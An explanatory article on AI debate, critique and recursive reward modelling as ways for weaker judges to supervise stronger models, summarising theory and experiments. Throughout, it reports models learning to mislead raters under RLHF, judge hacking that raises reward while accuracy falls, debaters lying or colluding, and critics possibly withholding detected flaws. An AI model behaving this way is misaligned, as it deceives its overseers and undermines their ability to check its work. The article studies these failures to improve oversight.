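# AI debate and recursive critique: how models have been set to check one another before a judge

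## Why train models against each other before a judge?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI in which two models argue over a question before a judge, whose verdict decides the reward each model receives in training. In a closely related method, usually called critique, one model produces an answer and another looks for flaws in it. Both belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise a system on tasks that its supervisor cannot check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate when language models were still too weak to test it, and experiments with arguments in ordinary language began some years later.

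The computer scientist Julian Michael described the difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, gave the examples of an agent working in a computer-security system and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A person watching either might have no idea whether it was behaving well.

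### How approval becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A computer can score a sum by checking it against the known answer. No such check exists for an essay or for the readability of a program, so developers use approval from a person or a language model instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as the score. In the variant that uses AI feedback, a language model can judge each output directly.

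The judge is the person or model that gives the verdict. Training on human or AI feedback is still the predominant method where nobody can check the output directly, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). One reason to use a model as the judge is that an AI agent's work can be too long for any person to read at the speed training requires. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

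*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how well human raters could judge in ten minutes whether a model's program worked. The programming problems came from a benchmark with about 34 tests per problem, but raters in a pilot study relied on their own tests, which were all simple and averaged 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest benchmark tests and 0 if it did not. After training, raters approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The trained model wrote tangled code with few helper functions, which pushed raters to rely on their tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of those tests.

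Although the reward used only two simple tests, it correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). The same thing happened on reading-comprehension questions with a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, where approval rose by 9.4 points. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's mistakes fooled people far less often. Their models were small, with seven billion parameters, and are now several generations old. The paper matters as history because the team used a standard training method and did not try to make the models misleading.

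### Why approval and accuracy come apart

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, the general name for scoring well by a route that the designers did not intend. A little arithmetic shows how it arises. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks down the rate at which a judge accepts answers as follows:

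acceptance rate = (share of answers that are right × share of right answers accepted) + (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted)

Zhou kept a model from reasoning at length, so it got only about 21 percent of a set of school mathematics problems right. The judge accepted 96 percent of its right answers and 65 percent of its wrong ones, or about 72 percent of all its answers (0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65). Training can raise that rate by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones more plausible, and the reward is the same either way. In Zhou's experiment, acceptance rose to 94 percent while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent, so the whole gain came from more plausible answers.

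The formula also means that approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is already right most of the time can gain little from persuasion. When Zhou let the model reason, it got 84 percent of a related set of problems right, and the gap shrank to about 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that are hard for the model, and many of those are tasks where people most need help with supervision.

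Accuracy can also fall outright. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the paper behind the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as its only judge. Accuracy rose, peaked and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Their intuition is that a judge's blind spots are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question, so a trick that fools the judge on one question earns reward on the others too. Liu and colleagues saw a similar divergence outside mathematics. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training judge's scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores began to drop.

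A better judge, or several judges, may not solve the problem. Zhou tried a panel of three models from different companies and accepted an answer only if all three agreed, but the panel still passed 55 percent of the wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws. This hypothesis explains the appeal of training a second model as an opponent, since it can keep looking for faults as the first one changes.

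### Who does what, and why checking may be easier

The proposer is the model that gives an answer or solution, and the critic is the model that looks for flaws in it. Many papers call them Alice and Bob. In a debate, both models are called debaters. Researchers mostly test these arrangements on questions whose correct answer, the ground truth, they know but hide from the judge.

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using both people and GPT-4 as consultants and giving them the wrong answer to defend half of the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of human-feedback training, in which a judge who cannot tell true from false teaches a model merely to sound truthful.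 Assigning wrong answers this often probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes, because a real assistant may be right far more than half of the time. Even so, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Using a model as a critic makes sense only if checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. Irving and colleagues take this idea from the theory of computation, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. For example, finding a route on a road map that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it. *Why is Your Language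 Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this problem as a test case and proves that a model can learn to tell right responses from wrong ones without becoming able to produce the right ones efficiently.

Some answers are hard even to check. A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level, is any good. But if two copies of AlphaZero play the game to the end, the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues hoped that an argument between models would likewise let a judge assess the answer to a hard question. For the program, the critic might supply one input on which it fails, so the judge would have to run only one test instead of thinking up 34. For a long proof, the critic might identify the line where the reasoning fails.

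This advantage has limits. A critic cannot show that an answer has no flaws, so a judge who hears no good objection has to trust that the critic looked hard. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. Finding a faulty step did not settle the verdict, because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. There is also evidence against the general assumption that verifying is easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which models appeared to be better at generating.

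### Zero-sum games, self-play and scoring rules

In a zero-sum game, one side gains what the other loses. Suppose two players, Even and Odd, each show a coin. If the coins match, Even wins 1 from Odd, and if they differ, Odd wins 1 from Even, so the payoffs add up to 0. Rewards in a debate may add up to 1 instead, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Kenton and colleagues took eight verdicts from the judge on each exchange, and if six favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

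An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If Even shows heads 70 percent of the time, Odd can win an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round by always showing tails. If both show heads half the time, neither can raise its average above 0 by changing strategy.

Self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, trains a model by having copies of it play against each other. If one model plays both sides of the coin game and starts with heads 70 percent of the time in each role, the copy playing Odd earns more from tails and begins to show it more often. Once it shows tails 80 percent of the time, the copy playing Even can earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a round by showing tails too. Both copies stop having a reason to change only when each shows heads half the time, and training may circle around that point without settling there. OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that it had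 no theoretical guarantee that self-play would reach the best play in a debate either.

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecaster who believes rain has a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for forecasting 70 percent, and 0.30 for forecasting 100 percent. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges with a logarithmic rule, which is also proper, so a judge who was 80 percent sure had reason to report 80 percent. Scoring a forecast requires a known answer or an observed event, and a developer who has to rely on a judge's verdict usually has neither.

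### Three uses of the word "debate"

Researchers use "debate" for three different activities. One is a training game meant to produce a more accurate reward. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and the rest of the exchange.

Debate can also help a judge who reads both sides and then picks an answer, even if the debaters were never trained to win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment on this use of debate, which accounted for the judges' prior beliefs so as to attribute only the change in those beliefs to the debate. Success here does not guarantee success in training, because debaters that inform a judge when they are only following a prompt may learn to fool the judge once their reward depends on winning.

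The term "multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different procedure, in which several copies of a model exchange answers, revise their own and then vote. The copies do not compete and no judge rewards them, so the procedure does nothing to solve the supervision problem. The discussion does not seem to add much accuracy either. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave questions from seven benchmarks to five copies of a small model. A majority vote on the copies' first answers averaged 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 73.8 percent for the best debate setup.

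Three kinds of schemes make models compete in the hope of getting honest answers. In debate, two models argue against each other and the judge names a winner. In critique, a proposer gives an answer, a critic reports flaws in it, and the judge uses the report to decide whether to accept the answer. The distinction between these two is loose, and Kenton and colleagues call their game between a proposer and a critic a debate. In the third kind, described in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), competing predictors forecast what would follow from each possible action. Each predictor's reward is its own score under a proper scoring rule minus the average score of its rivals, so the reward depends on what actually happens.

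## How is debate meant to reward the truth?

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning.

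The judge is given instructions in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater that "said the most useful true thing". Each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, whereas in a courtroom or a school debating contest someone has to defend the weaker case. A debater can therefore argue for the truth if that seems likely to win.

### The premise

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose both debaters give the same false answer, one the judge finds attractive, and each wins half the time. If one debater can switch to the true answer and expose the flaw in the false one, it will win more than half the time, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. If both tell the truth instead, a debater that switches to a lie gets refuted and wins less often, so neither has a reason to switch. Both steps depend on the original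 claim, because if refutations fail, the same reasoning makes lying stable and honesty unstable.

Refutations might fail because the judge cannot follow them, or because the liar always has another plausible reply. The post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that if a dishonest debater can keep arguing forever, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

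Irving and colleagues' early evidence that debate favors honesty came from an informal game between people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. They could say anything, but each could also reveal one pixel, which was guaranteed to be genuine. In a typical game, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and the honest debater replies that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. Each lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, until the two disagree about a single pixel and the honest debater reveals it. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest debater tended to win, though they had not yet tested this in a formal experiment.

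### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

A debate on a large question can be short because the debaters follow only one line of disagreement instead of covering everything there is to say. For example, two debaters are asked for the best holiday destination. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater that changes its answer halfway, say to Hawaii, loses, because otherwise the dispute would never narrow.

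Counting prime numbers, an example Irving and colleagues use in general form, shows the narrowing more exactly. As a small case, suppose the proposer claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are actually 18. The rules require the proposer to split its claim into two halves, and the critic then chooses which half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's claim | Proposer's split | Critic disputes |
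|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 primes | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 in 48–55, 2 in 56–63 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 in 48–51, 1 in 52–55 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 in 48–49, 0 in 50–51 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 at 48, 1 at 49 | 49 |

The judge now has to decide whether 49 is prime. It is 7 × 7, so the critic wins. The judge's only other task was to check that each pair of counts added up. The proposer could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, so the critic always has a false count to dispute. If the proposer had claimed 18 and split it honestly, every challenge would have ended at a true statement. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute over a million numbers takes about 20 steps.

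The same method might work on matters the judge barely understands. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. A critic says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the dispute narrows to one inference that the judge can check by logic alone, without knowing what the terms mean. The critic has accepted everything before the first mistake it claims to find, so it cannot keep moving its objection. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they had no evidence that people could judge such inferences reliably.

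### What a weak judge can settle

To get a general result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Alone, such a judge can settle the problems in P. If a model gives it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP. With a critic added, it can settle whether some answer survives every objection. Each further turn adds another layer. With a third turn, the judge can settle whether one debater can make a statement that, whatever the rival replies, can be followed by another that convinces the judge.

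If the number of turns may also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, as well as counting the primes below very large numbers and working out who wins a perfectly played game of Go with a turn limit. Debate can settle these problems because any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses, and a debate plays out one path through that chain.

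The theorem makes the strong assumption of optimal play, which means that each debater finds a winning statement whenever one exists. In the prime game, the critic must know which half of the count is wrong, so it has to be able to count primes itself. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits, or 2^100 steps when n is 200. No real model could do this, so Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It suggests that a weak judge need not limit a debate, but it does not show how far real debaters would get.

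Self-play may also cycle between strategies, as in the coin game. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One then starts lying again and wins for a while.

### A test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen inked pixels, which it did correctly 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a false digit that it had to declare in advance. The judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely.

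With six pixels revealed, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images. With four, it won on 85.2 percent, while a judge shown four random pixels was right 48.2 percent of the time. If anything, these win rates understate how well the honest player did, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a loss if any of them won. In one game, the liar revealed the lower curve of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the honest player responded by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink.

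When the liar did not have to declare its lie in advance, it could win through any wrong guess by the judge, and so could change its story during the game. The honest player's win rate then fell substantially, to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. The four-pixel rate is only about 11 points better than with random pixels.

The experiment's setup favours debate in two other ways. The players could choose pixels misleadingly but could not lie about them, whereas most statements in a verbal debate could be false. The players were also search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The result therefore shows what happens when strong players debate before a fixed judge, but not whether training would produce such players.

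### Cross-examination

Holding a debater to its earlier claims is harder when it argues in words than when it points to pixels, because words can be vague. Suppose a proposer claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It can list 2, 3 and 5 if the critic disputes the first half, or 5 and 7 if the critic disputes the second. Either list is defensible on its own, so the debate never reveals that 5 was counted twice.

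Cross-examination closes this loophole. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as letting the debaters and the judge question separate copies of either debater, which cannot communicate with each other. The critic can ask a copy of the proposer whether 5 belongs to the lower range, without the copy knowing which half is under dispute. Either answer rules out one of the two lists. This is easy to arrange with language models, since the developer only has to remove the earlier messages from the copy's input. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long just to write out.

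### Making honesty affordable

Cross-examination does nothing by itself about the computing power that optimal play demands. If telling the truth takes vastly more work than lying, real models may learn to lie. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must need very little human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues achieve this with a simple protocol:

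1. The proposer writes out every step of its work. Where a step calls for human judgement, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The critic points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If the step is right, the proposer wins, and otherwise the critic does.

A dishonest proposer must have made at least one wrong step, because correct steps throughout would have led to the correct answer. The critic can find that step by redoing the work. If the proposer is honest, there is no wrong step for the critic to find. Neither side needs much more computation than the task itself takes.

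Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to draft legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Normally, a lawyer would have to read a whole contract to score one training example. Under the debate protocol, the lawyer checks a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

People do not always agree, so the main theorem treats each human judgement as a probability. Suppose a proposer reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out one study because it predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic disputes this prediction, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

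The theorem works well only if small errors in these probabilities do not add up to a large change in the final answer. A number K measures this sensitivity, and the amount of human judgement needed grows with K². For a given K, that amount does not depend on the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With K equal to 1 and the constants printed in the protocol, the judge would have to sample one disputed judgement about 20 million times, although the version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants. The theorem describes how the amount of judgement grows and does not estimate how much would be needed in practice.

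It also requires that the work can be written as steps a person could judge, even if nobody ever reads them all, and that the debaters can predict those judgements very accurately. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the first requirement may fail in practice. A model may have learned efficient shortcuts from its training data, and spelling these out in steps a person could check might take far too long. Breaking the shortcuts down only where the critic objects would save work, but it allows obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras try to overcome this problem with a different protocol in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*.

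### Is a second debater necessary?

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful but untrusted machine. However, their methods need a mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. If a result depends on a million unpredictable judgements all being correct, a checker facing one machine has to verify all of them, whereas in a debate a critic can point to the one that is wrong.

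Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful. They show that a single model is enough when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. The checker can then verify a random sample. They argue that this condition is natural for human judgement, since a result that changes when a few fallible people change their minds does not mean much. This argument is reasonable for an opinion survey, but less so for a contract in which one clause can matter more than all the rest.

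### How little the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge must look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits, or single yes-or-no values, that a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. They treat a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads

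log₂(s) + 3 bits,

where log₂(s) bits give the number of the disputed gate, and the other three are its claimed output and its two inputs. A circuit of a million gates takes 23 bits, and one of a billion gates takes 33.

The judge's own reasoning can go through the same procedure. The proposer writes out how a careful judge would have reasoned about the debate, and the judge checks only the step the critic objects to, rather than reading and weighing a long debate. For any problem that a polynomial-length debate can settle, the judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every part of the question, no method can do much better, even if the judge makes random choices.

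The paper gives the example of a million-bit question, which it says takes only about 20 queries however hard the problem is. But 20 is the minimum, log₂(1,000,000). The actual number depends on the size of the circuit that represents the judge, and a circuit with a trillion gates would take 43. Both numbers are tiny, but the theorem again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and the transcript may be immensely long even though the judge reads very little of it. A single bit also holds far less information than a considered opinion on whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models would need so little reading.

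### When honest play is the best play

In all these protocols, a debater can make a claim about a whole range or calculation and must then defend it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied debates in which the debaters can only reveal separate facts, as in the digit game. Each debater reveals one true fact per round. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to show. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

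If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, an honest debater can reveal all of them, and the truth wins. With even one more relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey identify three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its joints are sound, and the judge thinks each joint is as likely to be faulty as sound. An honest debater with ten turns can show ten sound joints, which still leaves the judge thinking that the bridge has about one chance in a thousand of being safe. The liar only has to talk about something else.
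- Some debates are unstable. If the question is whether a count is odd or even, every hidden fact can reverse the answer, so the judge learns nothing until the last one appears.
- Some facts are distracting. A liar can reveal something that looks damaging but has an innocent explanation, and the honest debater has to spend one or more turns explaining it.

The odd-or-even case shows how much high-level claims can help a judge. A judge who hears only separate facts might need all 64 to learn whether a count over 64 items is odd, while the halving game settles the count itself in six steps. Kovařík and Carey therefore think that such claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, are critical to debate's success.

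In one model of debate, if swapping the order in which the debaters speak makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from the truth. The worst-case error is at least half the gap between the judge's final estimates under the two orders. The order makes no difference when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car.

The number of debaters can matter too. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters that know the answer to a question with two possible answers. They declare their answers in turn, then present evidence to a person who adds it up without considering who selected it. In the model, true answers can be slightly easier or slightly harder to support than false ones. The debaters that backed the winning answer share the reward, and each may also care a little whether the person reaches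 the right answer.

When two debaters take opposite sides, the amounts of evidence are equal, so the slight edge decides the outcome. Both debaters tell the truth if the edge favours truth, even if they would slightly prefer the person to be wrong, and both lie if it favours falsehood, even if they are slightly benevolent. The two-debater case therefore depends on the 2018 premise that the truth is easier to defend. With three debaters, the majority wins because an extra advocate outweighs the slight edge. The outcome then depends on the debaters' own preference, so they all lie if they are slightly malicious and all tell the truth if they are slightly benevolent. Larger even numbers behave like two and larger odd numbers like three. Sornwanee concludes that designers should choose the number of debaters to suit the debaters' motives, but a designer who knew those motives would need debate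 much less.

### When the debaters have to learn what persuades the judge

Most of this theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides, but in training they have to learn this from its verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model this learning as a series of rounds in which the proposer answers a question, the critic argues against the answer, and both see the verdict but never the truth. The proposer's loss is the number of verdicts against it, and the critic's loss is the number in the proposer's favour.

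Some rounds are unwinnable for the critic, because the proposer is right and has made an argument that nothing can refute. The critic's regret is its loss minus the number of these rounds, while the proposer's regret is the same as its loss. Wrong answers can only occur in the remaining rounds, and in each of those exactly one debater loses. Hence

number of wrong answers ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret.

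If both debaters keep their regret low, the proposer must mostly be right. Keeping their losses low does not guarantee this. A critic that prepares for the worst case has to imagine a proposer that is irrefutable in every round. The critic always loses to that proposer, so by this standard all its strategies are equally good, including agreeing with everything.

Lechner and colleagues show the damage with one repeated yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The strong argument makes the judge give the right answer. After the weak argument, the judge accepts whatever the critic replies. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after a loss. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic agrees, the proposer never loses and keeps giving the wrong answer, so on average at least a quarter of all its answers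 are wrong. If the critic always contradicts the proposer, the weak argument always fails, and the expected number of wrong answers over the whole run is at most 1.5. A critic trained by reinforcement learning would probably learn that contradicting wins more verdicts, so the example is mainly an objection to defining good play by worst-case loss.

In a second example, debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake, while opponents that minimize regret can be wrong in half of the rounds. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating models deserves more attention. But both cooperating debaters in their example aim for the right answer, which a supervisor cannot assume. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, and worried that the two could collude on consistent lies, since there is no prior definition of honesty to check them against.

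The judge's mistakes do disproportionate harm in this model. Suppose debaters could learn a problem with d mistakes if every verdict were right, but the judge gives up to k wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems in debate, every learner then makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by comparison, k wrong labels lead to little more than k mistakes when k is large.

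## How do critique schemes keep the critic honest?

A critic's report is also the output of a model, so it needs checking too. Rewarding the critic for every flaw the judge accepts can encourage it to invent plausible ones, while penalizing it for every flaw the judge rejects may lead it to withhold real flaws that are hard to explain. In a debate, the proposer can answer a false objection, and Kenton and colleagues train their critic in such a game. Most critique schemes give the proposer no chance to reply, so they need some other check on the critic, and perhaps a check on that check. The checking can end with a person, a test outside the models, or a final critique that nobody checks.

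### An answer, a critique and a critique of the critique

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what judging a critique involves. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir.

1. The answer works out the file's full path and checks that it begins with "/safedir".
2. The critique objects that a folder with a similar name, or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), could get past this check. It recommends a function that compares whole folder names. It also complains that the program opens files only for reading, although some users may need to write.
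3. A critique of the critique, added here for illustration, might run as follows. The first objection is right, because "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir". The recommended function would stop that file but not a symbolic link, because it compares paths as written and does not follow links. The second objection is a quibble, since nobody asked for writing.

A reviewer who would never have thought of the similar folder name can confirm the problem by comparing two strings, but needs more knowledge to see that the recommended fix is incomplete. Judging a critique can therefore be much easier than writing one, though still takes some skill.

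### Training helpers for the judge

The idea of using trained models to help judge other models dates from the same year as debate. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, called their version recursive reward modelling. A person first trains a simple assistant by rating its work. The assistant then helps the person rate a more capable model, which can help rate the next one.

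Suppose the goal is to train a model to write fantasy novels. Nobody can read every draft training produces, so AI assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks themselves, so a person can rate the assistants' work directly. Those ratings are the assistants' reward. The person also rates the novels with the assistants' help, and that rating is the reward for the model that writes them.

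A person makes the final judgment at every level but relies on the assistants for more and more of the work. If no assistant checks some aspect of the novel, nothing constrains the model writing it there. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division omits. They leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next model. They also assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it, but admit that this can fail for yes-or-no questions. Judging a bare "yes" may take as much work as answering the question, unless the model also has to explain its answer.

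*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related method, iterated amplification. A person splits a question into smaller ones, several copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer by itself. At first its answers are random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer unaided. Once the model can answer those, the person can use its help on slightly harder ones, and so on. For example, a person might ask about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document while reading only small parts of it.

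The version that Christiano and colleagues tested had no critic and gave no reward for persuasion, because the model learned by imitating answers combined from the answers to smaller questions. The method still relies on a person to notice when one of those smaller answers is wrong. They tried it on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The model learned almost as quickly as when it was trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers in ordinary training. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments didn't test whether people could divide up real questions.

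### What a model detects and what it says

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the first step of recursive reward modelling on language. Their model learned to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. It learned both tasks by imitating people's examples, so training did not reward it for inventing flaws.

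The researchers then asked paid labelers to find as many flaws in summaries as they could. Those who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50 percent more. On the model's own summaries, unaided labelers found a flaw 54 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Aided labelers found one 78 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9.

The labelers might have found more flaws only because they accepted false critiques. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The summary writers judged 71 percent of the critiques made with help to be valid, compared with 73 percent of those made without, so the extra critiques were hardly less reliable. The writers, who made the final check, knew of the flaw they had planted but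 could still misjudge a claim about another.

A critic that says only true things can also leave out flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two summaries and comparing two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each summary and a person rated how valid and serious the critiques were. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

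This does not prove that the model hid anything. It may have recognised the style of a careless writer without identifying any particular mistake. On addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques led to better choices, perhaps because false critiques were removed using an answer key. Still, the gap matters for training, because the proposer has no incentive to avoid a kind of flaw that critiques never mention.

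In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested whether the model could tell honest summaries from misleading ones. They scored each summary by the model's helpfulness rating for the summary's best critique, which amounts to a simple two-step debate. Generating more critiques made this method more accurate, but never as accurate as the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw. This may be because the helpfulness score favoured small complaints over serious ones.

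### Planting bugs to test the critic

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review programs written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded the critic for pleasing the judge. Contractors ranked several critiques of the same program, and the reward model learned from those rankings.

Contractors who could not tell a real bug from one the critic had made up would give misleading rankings. For most of the training data, contractors therefore first inserted subtle bugs into the program and described each one. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked new critiques of the altered program. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated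 tests.

An inserted bug gives the judge one fact against which to check the critic. It exposes a critique that misses the bug, but it cannot show whether the critique's other claims are true. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to contain invented ones. They built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It generates 28 critiques of a program and picks the one with the highest value of

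reward model's score + (length weight × number of passages criticized).

A larger weight favours long critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers did not know which weight would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate training run.

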